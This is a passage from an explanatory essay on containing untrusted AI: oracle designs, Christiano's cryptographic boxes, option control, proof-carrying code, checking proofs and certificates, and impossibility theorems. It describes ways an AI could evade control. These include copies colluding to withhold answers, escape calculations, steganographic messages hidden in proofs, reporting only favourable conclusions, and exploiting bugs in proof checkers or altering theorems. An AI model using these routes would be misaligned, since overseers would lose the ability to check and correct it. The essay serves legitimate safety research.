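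One objection is that the oracle learns very slowly. If the device hides one answer in 1,000, it takes half a million questions to produce 500 scored answers, and a question about next year's profits takes a year to score. Developers could speed this up by hiding every answer early in training, when the answers are worth little. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* goes further and hides answers only in the model the AI uses for planning. The AI works out the best answer for an imagined world where nobody reads it, while people in the real world read every answer. This avoids wasting answers, but the imagined world has to be accurate. If all the data come from published forecasts, the AI must estimate what would have happened without them, and any mistake about readers' reactions will affect its answer.

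Repeating a question after an erasure can defeat the design. Suppose that when an answer is erased, people ask identical oracles the same question until they get an answer they can read. Each oracle can then predict that if its own answer is hidden, people will read the same answer from another oracle. The profit that determines its reward becomes 4.2 + 0.6o again, so its best forecast returns to 10.5. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid repeating a question after an erasure. A developer can follow this rule itself, but it can't stop another company from asking a different oracle the same question.

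The design also limits which questions people can ask. An automatic system that the oracle cannot manipulate must be able to measure the true answer when nobody has read the forecast. To ask whether a treatment works, for example, doctors must be prepared to test it even if the oracle's answer is erased before they see it.

A more basic worry is the oracle's motives. When there is no erasure, the reward is zero whatever the answer, so it neither encourages nor discourages manipulating readers. The oracle gives a good answer only because it can't predict whether there will be an erasure. If it could, or if training produced an AI that cares about something other than this reward, people would be reading an answer of unlimited length from an AI with unknown aims. The low-bandwidth oracle's list would still limit what such an AI could say, so combining the two designs seems sensible where a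 short answer is enough.

### Removing the AI's choice of answer

In two essays from 2010, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explored how to use a hostile AI. One of them, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposes running the AI under *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer run an encrypted program without revealing anything about it except its length. The output is encrypted too, and people decrypt it only if it passes an automatic check. This is an attempt to enforce effect exclusivity with cryptography. Christiano acknowledged that known methods were very inefficient, and that a sufficiently powerful AI might recover the secret key from physical traces of the computations that use it.

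The encryption doesn't make the output safe to read, so he suggests asking for answers that are unique and automatically verifiable. If someone asks for the prime factors of a 1,000-digit number in ascending order, a filter can check that the factors are prime, are in order, and multiply to the right number. The answer may contain more than 3,000 bits, but only one answer passes, so the AI can't use those bits to send a message of its own. It can only choose whether to answer. The factors could still be dangerous, because some encryption relies on their being hard to find, but that danger comes from the question that was asked.

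So only the bits the AI is free to choose matter. If 1,024 answers would pass the filter, the AI has 10 bits of free choice, however long the answers are.

Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* tries to remove this freedom when a problem has many solutions. The AI gives its solution to a filter, which shows people only whether the solution is valid. The filter also reports at a fixed time, because otherwise the timing would carry information. If people could see which second of a ten-minute period the reply arrived in, the timing could carry as much as log₂ 600 ≈ 9.2 bits in addition to the one-bit answer.

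People then reconstruct a solution from many such reports. Suppose the valid solutions are 0110, 1010 and 1101, and a fresh copy of the AI handles each question:

- Can you find a solution that begins with 0? Yes.
- With 00? No, so it begins with 01.
- With 010? No, so it begins with 011.
- Is 0110 a solution? Yes.

If every copy tries its best, the result is 0110, the first solution in numerical order, and the AI has no influence over which solution is chosen. A more elaborate version would need only about 80 questions to extract a proof a trillion symbols long. But if almost every solution to a problem is harmful, the first one probably is too.

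The scheme depends on every "no" being honest. A "yes" can't be false, because the filter has checked a valid solution, but the AI can produce a false "no" by withholding one. If the first copy withholds 0110, the search continues among solutions that begin with 1 and ends at 1010. Christiano planned to prevent this by rewarding each copy that found a solution and destroying each copy that didn't. He assumed that every copy would value its own reward above anything that happened later.

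Commenters objected that the copies could cooperate without communicating. Each copy could work out that the others were in the same position, and some might sacrifice their own reward so that a harmful solution got through. A copy might also expect an escaped AI to reverse its punishment or give it something better. Christiano first replied that a copy facing the worst possible outcome had nothing to gain from later copies. He then conceded that nobody could prove how a rational AI would behave in this situation, and finally added to the essay that the scheme "doesn't work at all". He had said from the start that he didn't think boxing an AI was a good idea.

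His retraction affects the reconstruction of solutions, not problems with a single checkable answer. On such problems, co-operating copies can refuse to answer, but they can't change the answer. A formal oracle, an AI that may only choose the next valid step in a proof, is a more general attempt to keep only what a machine can check.

### Inventions, and weaker AIs

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object that people would want much more from a superhuman AI than prime factors. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI buried in concrete is safe but useless. If it may talk only to one person, Alice, who then builds its inventions without fully understanding them, she has become its arms and legs. In their view, asking the AI for a new technology already gives it enormous influence on the world, even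 if it never persuades Alice of anything.

The argument holds for inventions that people can't check, because nobody could rule out a hidden function in a machine that works on principles nobody understands. But the claim that letting an AI affect the world at all means losing the safety is too strong. An AI that finds a number's prime factors can affect the world through its answer, but it can't choose what the factors are. How much safety remains depends on how much of the output people can check and how much of it the AI can choose.

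Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers won't keep powerful AI isolated anyway. Companies give their systems internet access, let them run code and connect them to people's email because this makes money. A company that used its AI only to answer questions could lose out to less cautious competitors.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, he distinguishes between shaping what an AI wants and *option control*, which means changing what it can do or what it gains from each choice. Limiting an oracle to a list of answers is one way to remove dangerous options.

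Carlsmith's main worry is that an advanced AI may find strategies that people couldn't have thought of, or couldn't recognise as harmful while the AI carried them out. People writing a list of safe answers would then not know which uses to check. Oversight may also be too scarce or too slow. If reviewers check one answer in a hundred at random, a plan that needs 20 answers has a 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82 per cent chance of escaping review entirely. Even if they check one of the 20, they might see only a plausible "yes".

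Imperfect restrictions can still help, because they change the AI's incentives. In Carlsmith's framework, an AI misbehaves when its best harmful option looks better to it than its best harmless one. Suppose an AI values a successful escape at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and co-operation at 10. It will try to escape if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. Tighter restrictions that lower this chance from 20 to 5 per cent would make co-operation the better choice. Rewards that raise the value of co-operation to 25 would do the same, even if the chance of success stayed at 20 per cent.

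The calculation also explains why Christiano's scheme was so fragile, since it needed the reward to outweigh anything the AI could gain by cheating. Carlsmith acknowledges that rewards may achieve little once an AI is powerful enough to take whatever people could offer it. People also may not know what the AI values, and the AI has to believe they will keep their promises.

Carlsmith therefore thinks option control looks most promising for AI systems that are not yet superintelligent. Their harmful strategies are easier to foresee or detect, and people could use these systems to build better protections against stronger ones. Some of these weaker systems might secretly co-operate with the AI they are supposed to restrain, as Christiano's copies might with each other, so Carlsmith would rely mainly on systems that people have good reason to trust. For full superintelligence, he recommends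 being very sceptical of any plan that depends on blocking every dangerous option, and he expects that people will also need to know how to control the AI's motivations.

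## Accepting only outputs that come with a proof

A number's prime factors are safe to accept from an untrusted AI because a machine can check them. Proofs let machines check many other kinds of answers too. An AI that writes a program can also write a proof that the program meets a specification, and people can refuse to run any program that comes without a valid proof.

This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding it. Suppose 20 inference rules could apply at each step, and the shortest proof of a statement has 30 steps. There are 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, possible sequences of rules, so finding the proof may take a very capable system. A checker only has to confirm the 30 steps. The physicist Max Tegmark says in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that a checker for the proof language Metamath needs just 350 lines of Python, which is short enough for a person to understand completely.

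The checker also makes the AI's unreliability less of a problem. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the checker will reject it and force the model to try again. He would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code without one.

### Code that carries its own proof

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula described *proof-carrying code*, which allows a computer to run a program from a stranger safely. It works as follows:

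1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as "the program reads only from the list it receives".
2. The stranger writes a program and adds notes about what stays true each time a loop repeats.
3. A *condition generator* reads the program and produces a formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. The stranger proves the formula and sends the program with the proof.
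5. The owner's computer generates the formula again from the program it received, and checks that the proof establishes exactly this formula. If so, it runs the program.

Suppose the program adds up a list *a* with *n* entries, numbered from 0 to n − 1. It starts with i = 0. As long as i < n, it adds a[i] to the total and increases *i* by 1. The stranger's note is that *i* is never negative. The formula then has three parts:

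- 0 ≥ 0, so the note is true at the start.
- If i ≥ 0 and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n, so the program reads inside the list.
- If i ≥ 0, then i + 1 ≥ 0, so the note stays true.

Suppose an attacker changes "i < n" to "i ≤ n" in transit, so that the program also reads the memory just past the end of the list. The second part becomes "if i ≥ 0 and i ≤ n, then i < n", which is false when i = n. A false formula has no valid proof, so a sound checker rejects the program. Any altered program that passes the check still obeys the policy.

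The owner therefore doesn't need to know who wrote or handled the program. But the attacker could replace it with a program that reads nothing and always returns zero, because the policy doesn't require the total to be correct. The owner also has to trust the condition generator. If its programmers forgot that some instruction reads memory, the formula would omit those reads and the proof wouldn't cover them.

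### Can a formal oracle lie?

Russell's formal oracle applies the same idea to reasoning, since it may only choose the next valid step in a proof. He says such systems can only report true consequences of what people put in and "can't lie to you or try to manipulate you".

The first claim has a short proof. Let Γ be the set of premises, and let D_t be the list of statements after *t* steps. At the start, the list contains only the premises. At each step, the AI picks an inference rule and some statements from the list, and a checker adds the conclusion. The claim is that

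whenever every premise in Γ is true, every statement in D_t is true.

If the premises are true, every statement on the list after *t* steps is true. This holds for *t* = 0, because the list contains only premises. Suppose it holds after *t* steps. The next step applies a valid rule to statements already on the list, which are true if the premises are. A valid rule never leads from true statements to a false one, so the new statement is also true. By induction, the claim holds after any number of steps.

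The argument uses no facts about the AI, so it applies to an AI with any goals and any level of intelligence. It does assume that the rules are valid, that the checker applies them correctly, and that the AI can't add statements in any other way.

But the conclusions are only as reliable as the premises. Suppose a medical database contains both P, "drug A is safe for every adult", and not P, "drug A is not safe for every adult". Let Q be any statement, such as "drug B is safe". From P, the oracle can derive "P or Q", and from that and "not P" it can derive Q. Both steps are valid, and the theorem still holds, because no situation makes all the premises true.

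An AI trying to prove Q will therefore look for contradictions. With 10,000 premises, there are about 50 million pairs that might conflict, and some contradictions appear only when three or more premises are combined. The risk of contradiction is small in pure mathematics, because a few well-studied axioms are enough. It is larger in medicine, where premises come from thousands of studies, some of which are wrong.

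Even with true premises, an oracle can mislead people by choosing which conclusions to report. Suppose a trial measured 20 outcomes, and a drug improved 3 and worsened 17. The oracle could report only the 3 improvements, each with a valid proof. Russell's claim that the oracle can't manipulate people therefore goes too far, unless people choose the statements it has to prove.

The proof can also carry a message. If a proof contains 53 pairs of steps that could each go in either order, the AI can choose among 2⁵³ versions, enough to encode any eight-character password from a standard keyboard. The AI has even more freedom in naming intermediate results, because the names usually don't affect whether the checker accepts the proof.

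### Removing the AI's remaining choices

People can ask for a proof of a particular statement and look only at the checker's verdict. If the verdict always arrives at a fixed time, the AI can affect only whether it is "proved" or "not proved". The AI can't get a false statement accepted, but it can withhold a proof of a true one, so a missing proof doesn't show that the statement is false.

People who see only the checker's verdict lose whatever they would have learned from reading the proof, which may not be much when the proof is very long. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains about 17 million lines of code, too many for any person to check. The non-profit that develops Lean ran it through Lean's checker and declared "full confidence" in the result the next day. Most mathematicians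 will only ever use the verdict, but anyone who opens the files still sees text that an AI wrote.

Alternatively, people could accept only one canonical proof, such as the shortest, with ties going to the first in alphabetical order, so that the AI has no choice between proofs. But the checker would also need evidence that no shorter proof exists, which can be far harder to obtain than the proof itself. An easier measure is to have a trusted program rename every intermediate result and put independent steps in a standard order. This removes the password channel described above, but the AI can still choose between proofs that rest on different ideas.

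A program is harder to reduce to a verdict because people want to use it. If its specification allows exactly one output for each input, as the full sorting specification did, they can run the program on a sealed computer and release only its outputs at fixed times. The AI then has no influence over what they receive. If the specification allows ties, the AI can exploit them. For example, a route planner that must return a shortest route could choose the one that passes a particular shop whenever several are equally short. A rule for breaking ties would prevent this.

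Russell suggests that formal oracles could be a third option if humanity ever had to choose between shutting AI down and catastrophe. He thinks they could still provide safer cars and better medicine. Proofs about cars and medicine need premises about tyres and human cells, so they depend on the same kind of world model as the gatekeeper does. His safety argument is strongest for mathematics, where proofs need few premises and people can state exactly what they want proved.

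### Hardware that refuses unproved software

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro proposed extending this principle to powerful AI in general. People would write a specification, and a powerful AI would produce a tool and a proof that the tool meets the specification. Secure hardware would check the proof and run the tool only if the proof is valid. Similar hardware could control physical machines, allowing an action only if there is a proof that the action complies with the rules.

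Tegmark wants to make harm impossible, because trying to prevent it isn't enough against a superintelligent adversary. He points out that even the smartest AI can't break the laws of physics. But a proof relies on people's description of those laws and of the machine, and an adversary needs only one mistake in that description to get around the proof.

If the powerful AI can't write the tool directly, Tegmark suggests training a neural network to do the task and having another AI extract the method it learned. He and Ziming Liu tried this by training a network to add binary numbers. An automatic procedure turned what the network had learned into Python code. They then proved in Dafny that the method adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data.

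Tegmark calls addition a toy example. It has a short specification, and people already knew how to program it. The approach would be more valuable for skills that people can't program, such as recognising a pedestrian, but nobody can specify those skills either.

Omohundro argues that people can verify the program, controller or small network that a powerful AI produces without understanding or verifying the AI itself. The product may be simple even if the AI is not. If the AI can't prove that its product is safe, people shouldn't use the product where it could be dangerous. Verifying only the product avoids having to prove anything about the AI's billions of parameters. It also makes the AI's motives irrelevant to every property the specification covers.

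A critic replied that this approach would almost certainly be cripplingly uncompetitive if people required it for every potentially dangerous application, even after a huge effort to improve verification. The objection is strong for tasks that need a capable AI throughout. Suppose a hospital uses AI to calculate drug doses and to talk with patients about their symptoms. A small verified program can calculate the doses, but no small program can hold the conversations. A hospital that gave up the conversations would lose out to one that kept them, but if it kept them, the AI could still persuade a patient to take the wrong drug.

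The objection is much weaker if people require proofs only for a few critical machines, such as the pump that delivers the drug. Tegmark would also make it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without at least a quantitative limit on its risk, much as countries forbid drugs whose side effects nobody has measured. Companies bound by the same law would not lose business to each other by following it, but they could lose it to companies elsewhere.

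In a reply under *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro argues that adversaries will be much more powerful within a decade, and that AI will become much better at mathematics. He wants engineers to design systems from the start so that their safety can be proved. He concedes that the transition may bring great hardship and loss of life.

### When the checker is the target

All these designs concentrate trust in the checker, so an AI that wants a false statement accepted has a reason to look for bugs in it. Training may encourage this. Cade Metz of the *New York Times* describes AI systems learning to write better Lean code through trial and error. If the reward depends on Lean accepting a proof, training will also reinforce any trick that makes Lean accept an invalid one, as in the experiments with flawed checkers.

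Proof checkers can accept false proofs. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 passed both Lean and the independent checker Nanoda, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*. The post also reports that developers have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

Bugs outside the kernel can be just as misleading. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof of the theorem that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploited a flaw in a function that splits text, and the flaw affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The security firm found it while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6.

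A proof can also pass a perfect checker without proving what people asked for. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2026) warns that a language model may replace a problem with an easier one and prove that instead, without showing that the two are equivalent. An AI may also add an axiom that contains the hard part of the problem, or give the theorem contradictory assumptions, such as a whole number that is both even and odd, from which any conclusion follows. In December 2025, Jason Rute wrote on the Lean users' forum that AIs had so far rarely exploited Lean's quirks.

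Each of these problems has a partial remedy:

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Bug in the kernel | Check the proof again with kernels that other people wrote |
| Bug in the software around the kernel | Export the proof and check it in a separate program |
| Added axiom | List every axiom the proof uses |
| Contradictory assumptions | Give an example that satisfies all of them |
| Altered theorem | Have people write the statement, and compare the two automatically |
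| Wrong specification | Have experts review it, and test whether it excludes known bugs |

No single remedy is enough. For example, the bug behind the Collatz disproof also worked on exported proofs. A second checker works well against accidental errors because two teams rarely make the same mistake, but an attacker can look for a different bug in each checker and exploit both in one proof, as happened with the Collatz disproof. Each additional checker forces the attacker to find one more bug, and kernels are small, so they contain fewer bugs.

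People can also verify the checker itself. Ramana Kumar, who published the Collatz disproof to help launch his company, co-wrote Candle, a checker with a proof of its own correctness. Another checker has to verify that proof, so some trust is still needed, but a false theorem would have to get past two very different pieces of software.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that everyone who reviewed Kumar's disproof could see that it cheated, and so could Claude. The post offers a bet that within a year an incorrect "proof" will survive review by both people and AI, though at least one other researcher disagrees. An error seems more likely to go unnoticed in a proof about a company's payment software than in one about a famous conjecture, which attracts far more reviewers.

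### Proofs for 123 libraries

AI has greatly increased the amount of software that people can verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that formal verification used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects. The first section described the proofs about 123 open-source libraries that Anthropic and Theorem published in October 2026.

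The libraries in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with huge numbers of random inputs. Those tests were a good basis for specifications because they already recorded how a program should call each library and what counts as a failure. The proof assistant Rocq checked Claude's proofs. They total 180 million lines for 239 entry points, or about 750,000 lines per entry point. Reading them all at one line per second, without a break, would take almost six years.

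The proofs concern the compiled code, the instructions the processor carries out. Keles sees two advantages in this: the proofs don't depend on the compiler, and one model of the processor covers software in every programming language. Anyone relying on the proofs must still trust that model and the model of Linux.

RBC-Ukraine lists some of the bugs that Claude found along the way:

- a counter that could fall below zero while a library unpacked compressed data, which might make it write outside its memory;
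- a library that could read outside its memory if operations on files came in a certain order;
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files;
- a logic error that let users get round a restriction on loading files.

Claude also repaired bugs and proved the corrected versions. This is strong evidence that AI can do most of the work of verifying real software. It is weaker evidence that the software is correct, because the proofs established only that the libraries don't crash under the stated conditions. An image library that turned every photograph into a black square could have passed. Anthropic says the proofs do not mean the libraries are free of bugs. It expects better models and reusable proofs to make verification much cheaper.

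Google DeepMind proved much more about a single library. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how Gemini agents verified Signal's compiled encryption code. The agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematics behind the protocol, and 5.3 million more to prove that the compiled program does what the specification requires. They flagged about 1 per cent of the code for people to review. A proof like this would rule out a black-square error, because the specification defines the correct output. But such a specification takes much more work to write, and Signal's protocol already had a precise description.

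Benchmarks show that proofs have quickly become easier to produce. In the 2025 vericoding tests, people supplied the specifications, and existing language models wrote a program with an accepted proof for 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny but only 27 per cent in Lean. In the more recent *VeriContest* results, models wrote useless specifications for correct programs, which suggests that proofs are no longer the main difficulty.

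Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, reach the same conclusion from their work at a verification company. They discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe one of the company's software packages formally and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct.

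### What Keles objects to

Keles is optimistic about formal verification, but he trusts a bug report more than a claim that somebody has verified a system. Anyone can check a bug report by trying its one example. A verification claim covers every case, so one mistake in the definitions, the model or the checker can make all of it worthless.

Many bugs turn up at the boundary of a proof. *Who watches the watchers* describes how a programmer tested a verified version of the compression library zlib with random inputs and found bugs that didn't contradict the proofs. One was a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs. Another let an attacker make the program stop responding, because nobody had written a specification that ruled this out.

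Verified cryptography has had similar problems. In February 2026, Symbolic Software reported five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's cryptographic libraries. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* concedes that users also found bugs in the unverified code around HACL*, an older verified library whose code Cryspen still uses. Some of these bugs involved differences in the order in which processors store a number's bytes. Cryspen argues that the proofs let reviewers concentrate on much less code. That is a real benefit, and it doesn't contradict Keles's complaint about the word "verified".

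Keles also worries about the amount of software now called "formally verified." When people heard that seL4 was verified, they could assume that the theorem was worth proving, because the work took years and other researchers reviewed it. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by 10 and the amount of "formally verified" software by 1,000. Reviewers can't examine all the specifications, so the label is now much weaker evidence that a theorem was worth proving.

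This seems to be his most serious objection for AI safety, because a system that has to supply proofs will also have an incentive to supply the specifications. Naming the exact properties proved, as he proposes, would at least let reviewers focus on the statements that matter most.

He also doubts that the method can work for every kind of software. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define what the engine should do, but a seat's comfort depends on guidelines, taste and the people who sit in it. Much of what people want from an AI assistant is hard to define in the same way.

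### Certificates for a single action

A full proof is sometimes too long to send, or contains private data. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an AI agent attach a short cryptographic certificate to an action before carrying it out. The certificate shows that the action satisfies a formal policy, and a verifier can check it without trusting the agent, repeating its calculations or seeing its data. Gabbay calls this a cryptographic analogue of proof-carrying code.

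The method turns logic into arithmetic. Zero means true, and any positive number means false:

- "x = y" becomes (x − y)², which is zero only if the two are equal.
- "A and B" becomes A + B, which is zero only if both are zero.
- "A or B" becomes A × B, which is zero if either is zero.

Suppose an agent may pay only the amount on an invoice, and only to supplier 7 or supplier 12. If *a* is the payment, *v* the invoice amount and *p* the supplier's number, the policy becomes

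(a − v)² + (p − 7)² × (p − 12)² = 0.

A payment of £40 to supplier 12 for a £40 invoice gives 0 + 25 × 0 = 0, so it complies. If the agent sends the money to supplier 9 instead, the result is 0 + 4 × 9 = 36, so that payment does not comply.

To cover 1,000 payments at once, the method builds a polynomial whose value at 1 is the first amount, at 2 the second amount, and so on. It does the same for the invoices and the suppliers. The claim that every payment follows the policy then becomes a claim that two larger polynomials, each of degree below 4,000, are equal. If any payment broke the policy, the two would differ, and two different polynomials of such degree agree at fewer than 4,000 points. The verifier compares them at one random point after the agent has committed to both. If there are 2¹²⁸ points to choose from, a false claim passes with a probability of about one in 10³⁵. Cryptography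 keeps the payments secret.

Sometimes the certificate also has to show how the answer was calculated. In one of Gabbay's examples, the agent certifies that 2² = 4 with a table that also contains 2⁰ = 1 and 2¹ = 2, where each entry refers to the one it was calculated from. The check rejects a table that contains only 2² = 4, because the entry it was calculated from is missing.

Gabbay states that a certificate doesn't show that the policy is the right one. It also doesn't show that the data are genuine. An agent that can create invoices could write a fake one for £1 million, pay it to supplier 12 and produce a valid certificate.

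FlashProve, a prototype by Anthropic and several partners, instead certifies which language model produced a reply. Without such a proof, a company could secretly replace an expensive model with a cheap one, or serve a different model from the one that outside evaluators tested. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof takes up about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. When producing proofs, each graphics chip does about 1/72 as much work as it would otherwise.

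A FlashProve certificate can prove that a particular model gave a reply, but not that the reply is true or harmless. The team has proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, and one of the two verifiers comes with a proof that it accepts only what this theorem covers. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

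A mistake in the translated policy can go unnoticed for years. The cryptocurrency Zcash uses such certificates to show, without revealing who paid whom, that nobody spends the same coin twice. In June 2026, Zcash disclosed that one of the equations was missing, according to Axiom, a company that works on such proof systems. Anyone who noticed could have spent the same coin repeatedly and created unlimited counterfeit money, and the verifier would have correctly accepted every certificate. A security researcher found the flaw with the help of one of Anthropic's models, after four years of testing and audits had missed it.

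## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several theorems appear to rule out the methods described so far, but most of the conclusions researchers draw from them claim more than the theorems establish. Some researchers conclude that nobody can verify an AI agent, contain a superintelligence or stop every attack on a chatbot.

### Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* asks whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a program H could, someone could use it to write another program, G, which receives a program's code and works as follows:

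- If H predicts that the program would stop when run on its own code, G loops forever.
- If H predicts that it would loop forever, G stops.

Now run G on its own code. G does the opposite of whatever H predicts, so H is wrong about G.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

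Take the property "never deletes the archive". For any program *e* and input *w*, build a new program that

1. runs *e* on *w*, without letting it affect anything outside;
2. then deletes the archive.

The new program deletes the archive exactly when *e* stops on *w*. A checker that was always right about deletions would therefore solve the halting problem.

The same construction works for other properties. The second step becomes a program *q*, chosen so that exactly one of *q* and a program that runs forever without doing anything has the property. If *e* stops, the new program behaves like *q*. Otherwise, it runs forever without doing anything. Deciding whether the new program has the property would therefore again decide whether *e* stops.

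The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code itself. A text search can show whether a program contains a delete instruction. If that instruction is the only way to delete anything, a program without it cannot delete the archive.

### Why a sound verifier is still possible

A verifier that accepts only programs without a delete instruction is sound, but it also rejects some harmless programs, such as one whose delete instruction comes after a loop that never ends. Rice's theorem implies that no verifier can avoid all mistakes, but the mistakes can be limited to rejecting harmless programs.

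Let P be the set of safe programs, A the set that the verifier accepts, and O the set that people need to run. Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that always reaches a verdict and has A = P. As Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, points out, a gatekeeper only has to achieve

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The second half of this condition is soundness. The theorem doesn't determine whether the first half is achievable, because that depends on which programs people need. The Linux eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them, works this way and admits only those it can prove safe.

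The set A will always leave out some safe programs. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. A verifier that had to classify this program correctly would have to settle the conjecture, but a sound verifier can reject the program until somebody does.

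For every sound verifier, someone could also write a safe program that it would not accept. The program searches for a proof of its own safety that the verifier would accept, and deletes the archive if it finds one. If such a proof existed, the program would delete the archive, so the verifier would have accepted an unsafe program. A sound verifier never does this, so no such proof exists, the search never ends, and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the verifier. Pérez-Acle wrote such a program for each of four simple verifiers, and none accepted the program written for it. This limit matters little in practice because nobody needs to run these programs.

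A time limit makes the question decidable, because the checker can run each program until the limit. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case, because a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to do this within the limit, the prediction is wrong.

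Pérez-Acle's simulations show that a checker's accuracy depends heavily on whether programs are random or written to defeat it. Of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Watching each program for 8 steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, and watching for 128 steps missed none. Pérez-Acle then wrote programs to defeat seven checkers that were faster than running a program to its time limit. Each checker misjudged the program written to defeat it at every time limit tested.

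One of those seven checkers rejected everything, so its mistake was to reject a safe program. Rejecting safe programs makes a checker less useful but not less safe. An optimiser can defeat a short test by writing a program that does nothing unsafe until the test is over. If a verifier is sound, it rejects every unsafe program the optimiser writes.

### Can a superintelligence be contained?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies the halting problem to AI. It calls a superintelligent machine *containable* if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would harm people and lets it act otherwise.

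"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" argues that no algorithm can predict, for all programs, whether a program will harm people. The proof uses a program that first runs an arbitrary program and then harms people. The harm happens only if the arbitrary program halts, so predicting it would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The paper applies this result to a superintelligence by assuming that the superintelligence's program can simulate every other program and has at least one action that harms people. It dismisses formal verification because the method works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling, and argues that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty can't be restricted in that way.

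*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), argues that engineers want to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that engineers could design an AI that surpasses people at every task they routinely face but doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. It accepts that a complex AI may still have consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

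CSER is right about the logic. Compare two claims:

- For every checker, there is a program that it fails to judge correctly.
- There is a program that no checker judges correctly.

Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no single algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would cause harm. Their conclusion about a particular superintelligence needs something like a stronger claim, that for some individual program and input, no algorithm gives the right answer. That claim is false, because for any one program and input, either a checker that always answers "harmful" or one that always answers "harmless" is right. This doesn't tell us which checker is right, but it means we can't conclude from computability theory alone that a particular machine's safety is unknowable.

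Their definition of containment also requires allowing harmless actions, so a strategy that blocked every action wouldn't count, even though it would prevent all harm the machine could do by acting. The earlier £100 payment limit avoids the problem in another way. The verified software can refuse a payment over the limit when the AI requests it, so it doesn't need to predict whether the AI will ever try to overspend. This works even if the AI can simulate every possible program, so containment doesn't depend on CSER's suggestion about subroutines.

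That matters because many current agents write and run their own code. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that a list of approved tools offers little protection if it includes an interpreter, which runs any program it receives. The agent can call the approved interpreter and pass it a forbidden program as data. The paper also proves that no guardrail can block all the programs that compute the same function as some dangerous program without blocking any others.

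This is a good argument against giving an agent an interpreter with full access to a computer. It doesn't justify the paper's title, because a guardrail can limit what programs do without recognising which functions they compute. If the interpreter runs in a sealed sandbox and every outside effect goes through the payment interface, the agent can run any computation and still can't spend more than £100. The guarantee then depends on the sandbox staying sealed, which is again the assumption of effect exclusivity.

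Real agents have finite memory and limited time, which makes their safety decidable in principle. Franco and Gershenson prove that the problem is still PSPACE-complete, so every known general method takes impractically long in the worst case. They also find that individually safe agents can be unsafe together. Neither result rules out building an agent whose safety is easy to prove.

The impossibility theorems show only that no procedure can read the code of every possible AI and correctly sort the harmful from the harmless. They don't rule out containing one AI behind a narrow interface, although people still have to decide which actions are harmless.

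### Does complexity make compliance unprovable?

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) looks for a limit on verification in the complexity of an AI's situation. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A string of a million random bits almost always has a complexity of about a million, because no much shorter program can print it.

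Hasan combines an AI's input, its output and the policy it must follow into one string *x*. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. The theorem says that for any sound formal theory T of a suitable kind, and for all large enough *n*, T can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

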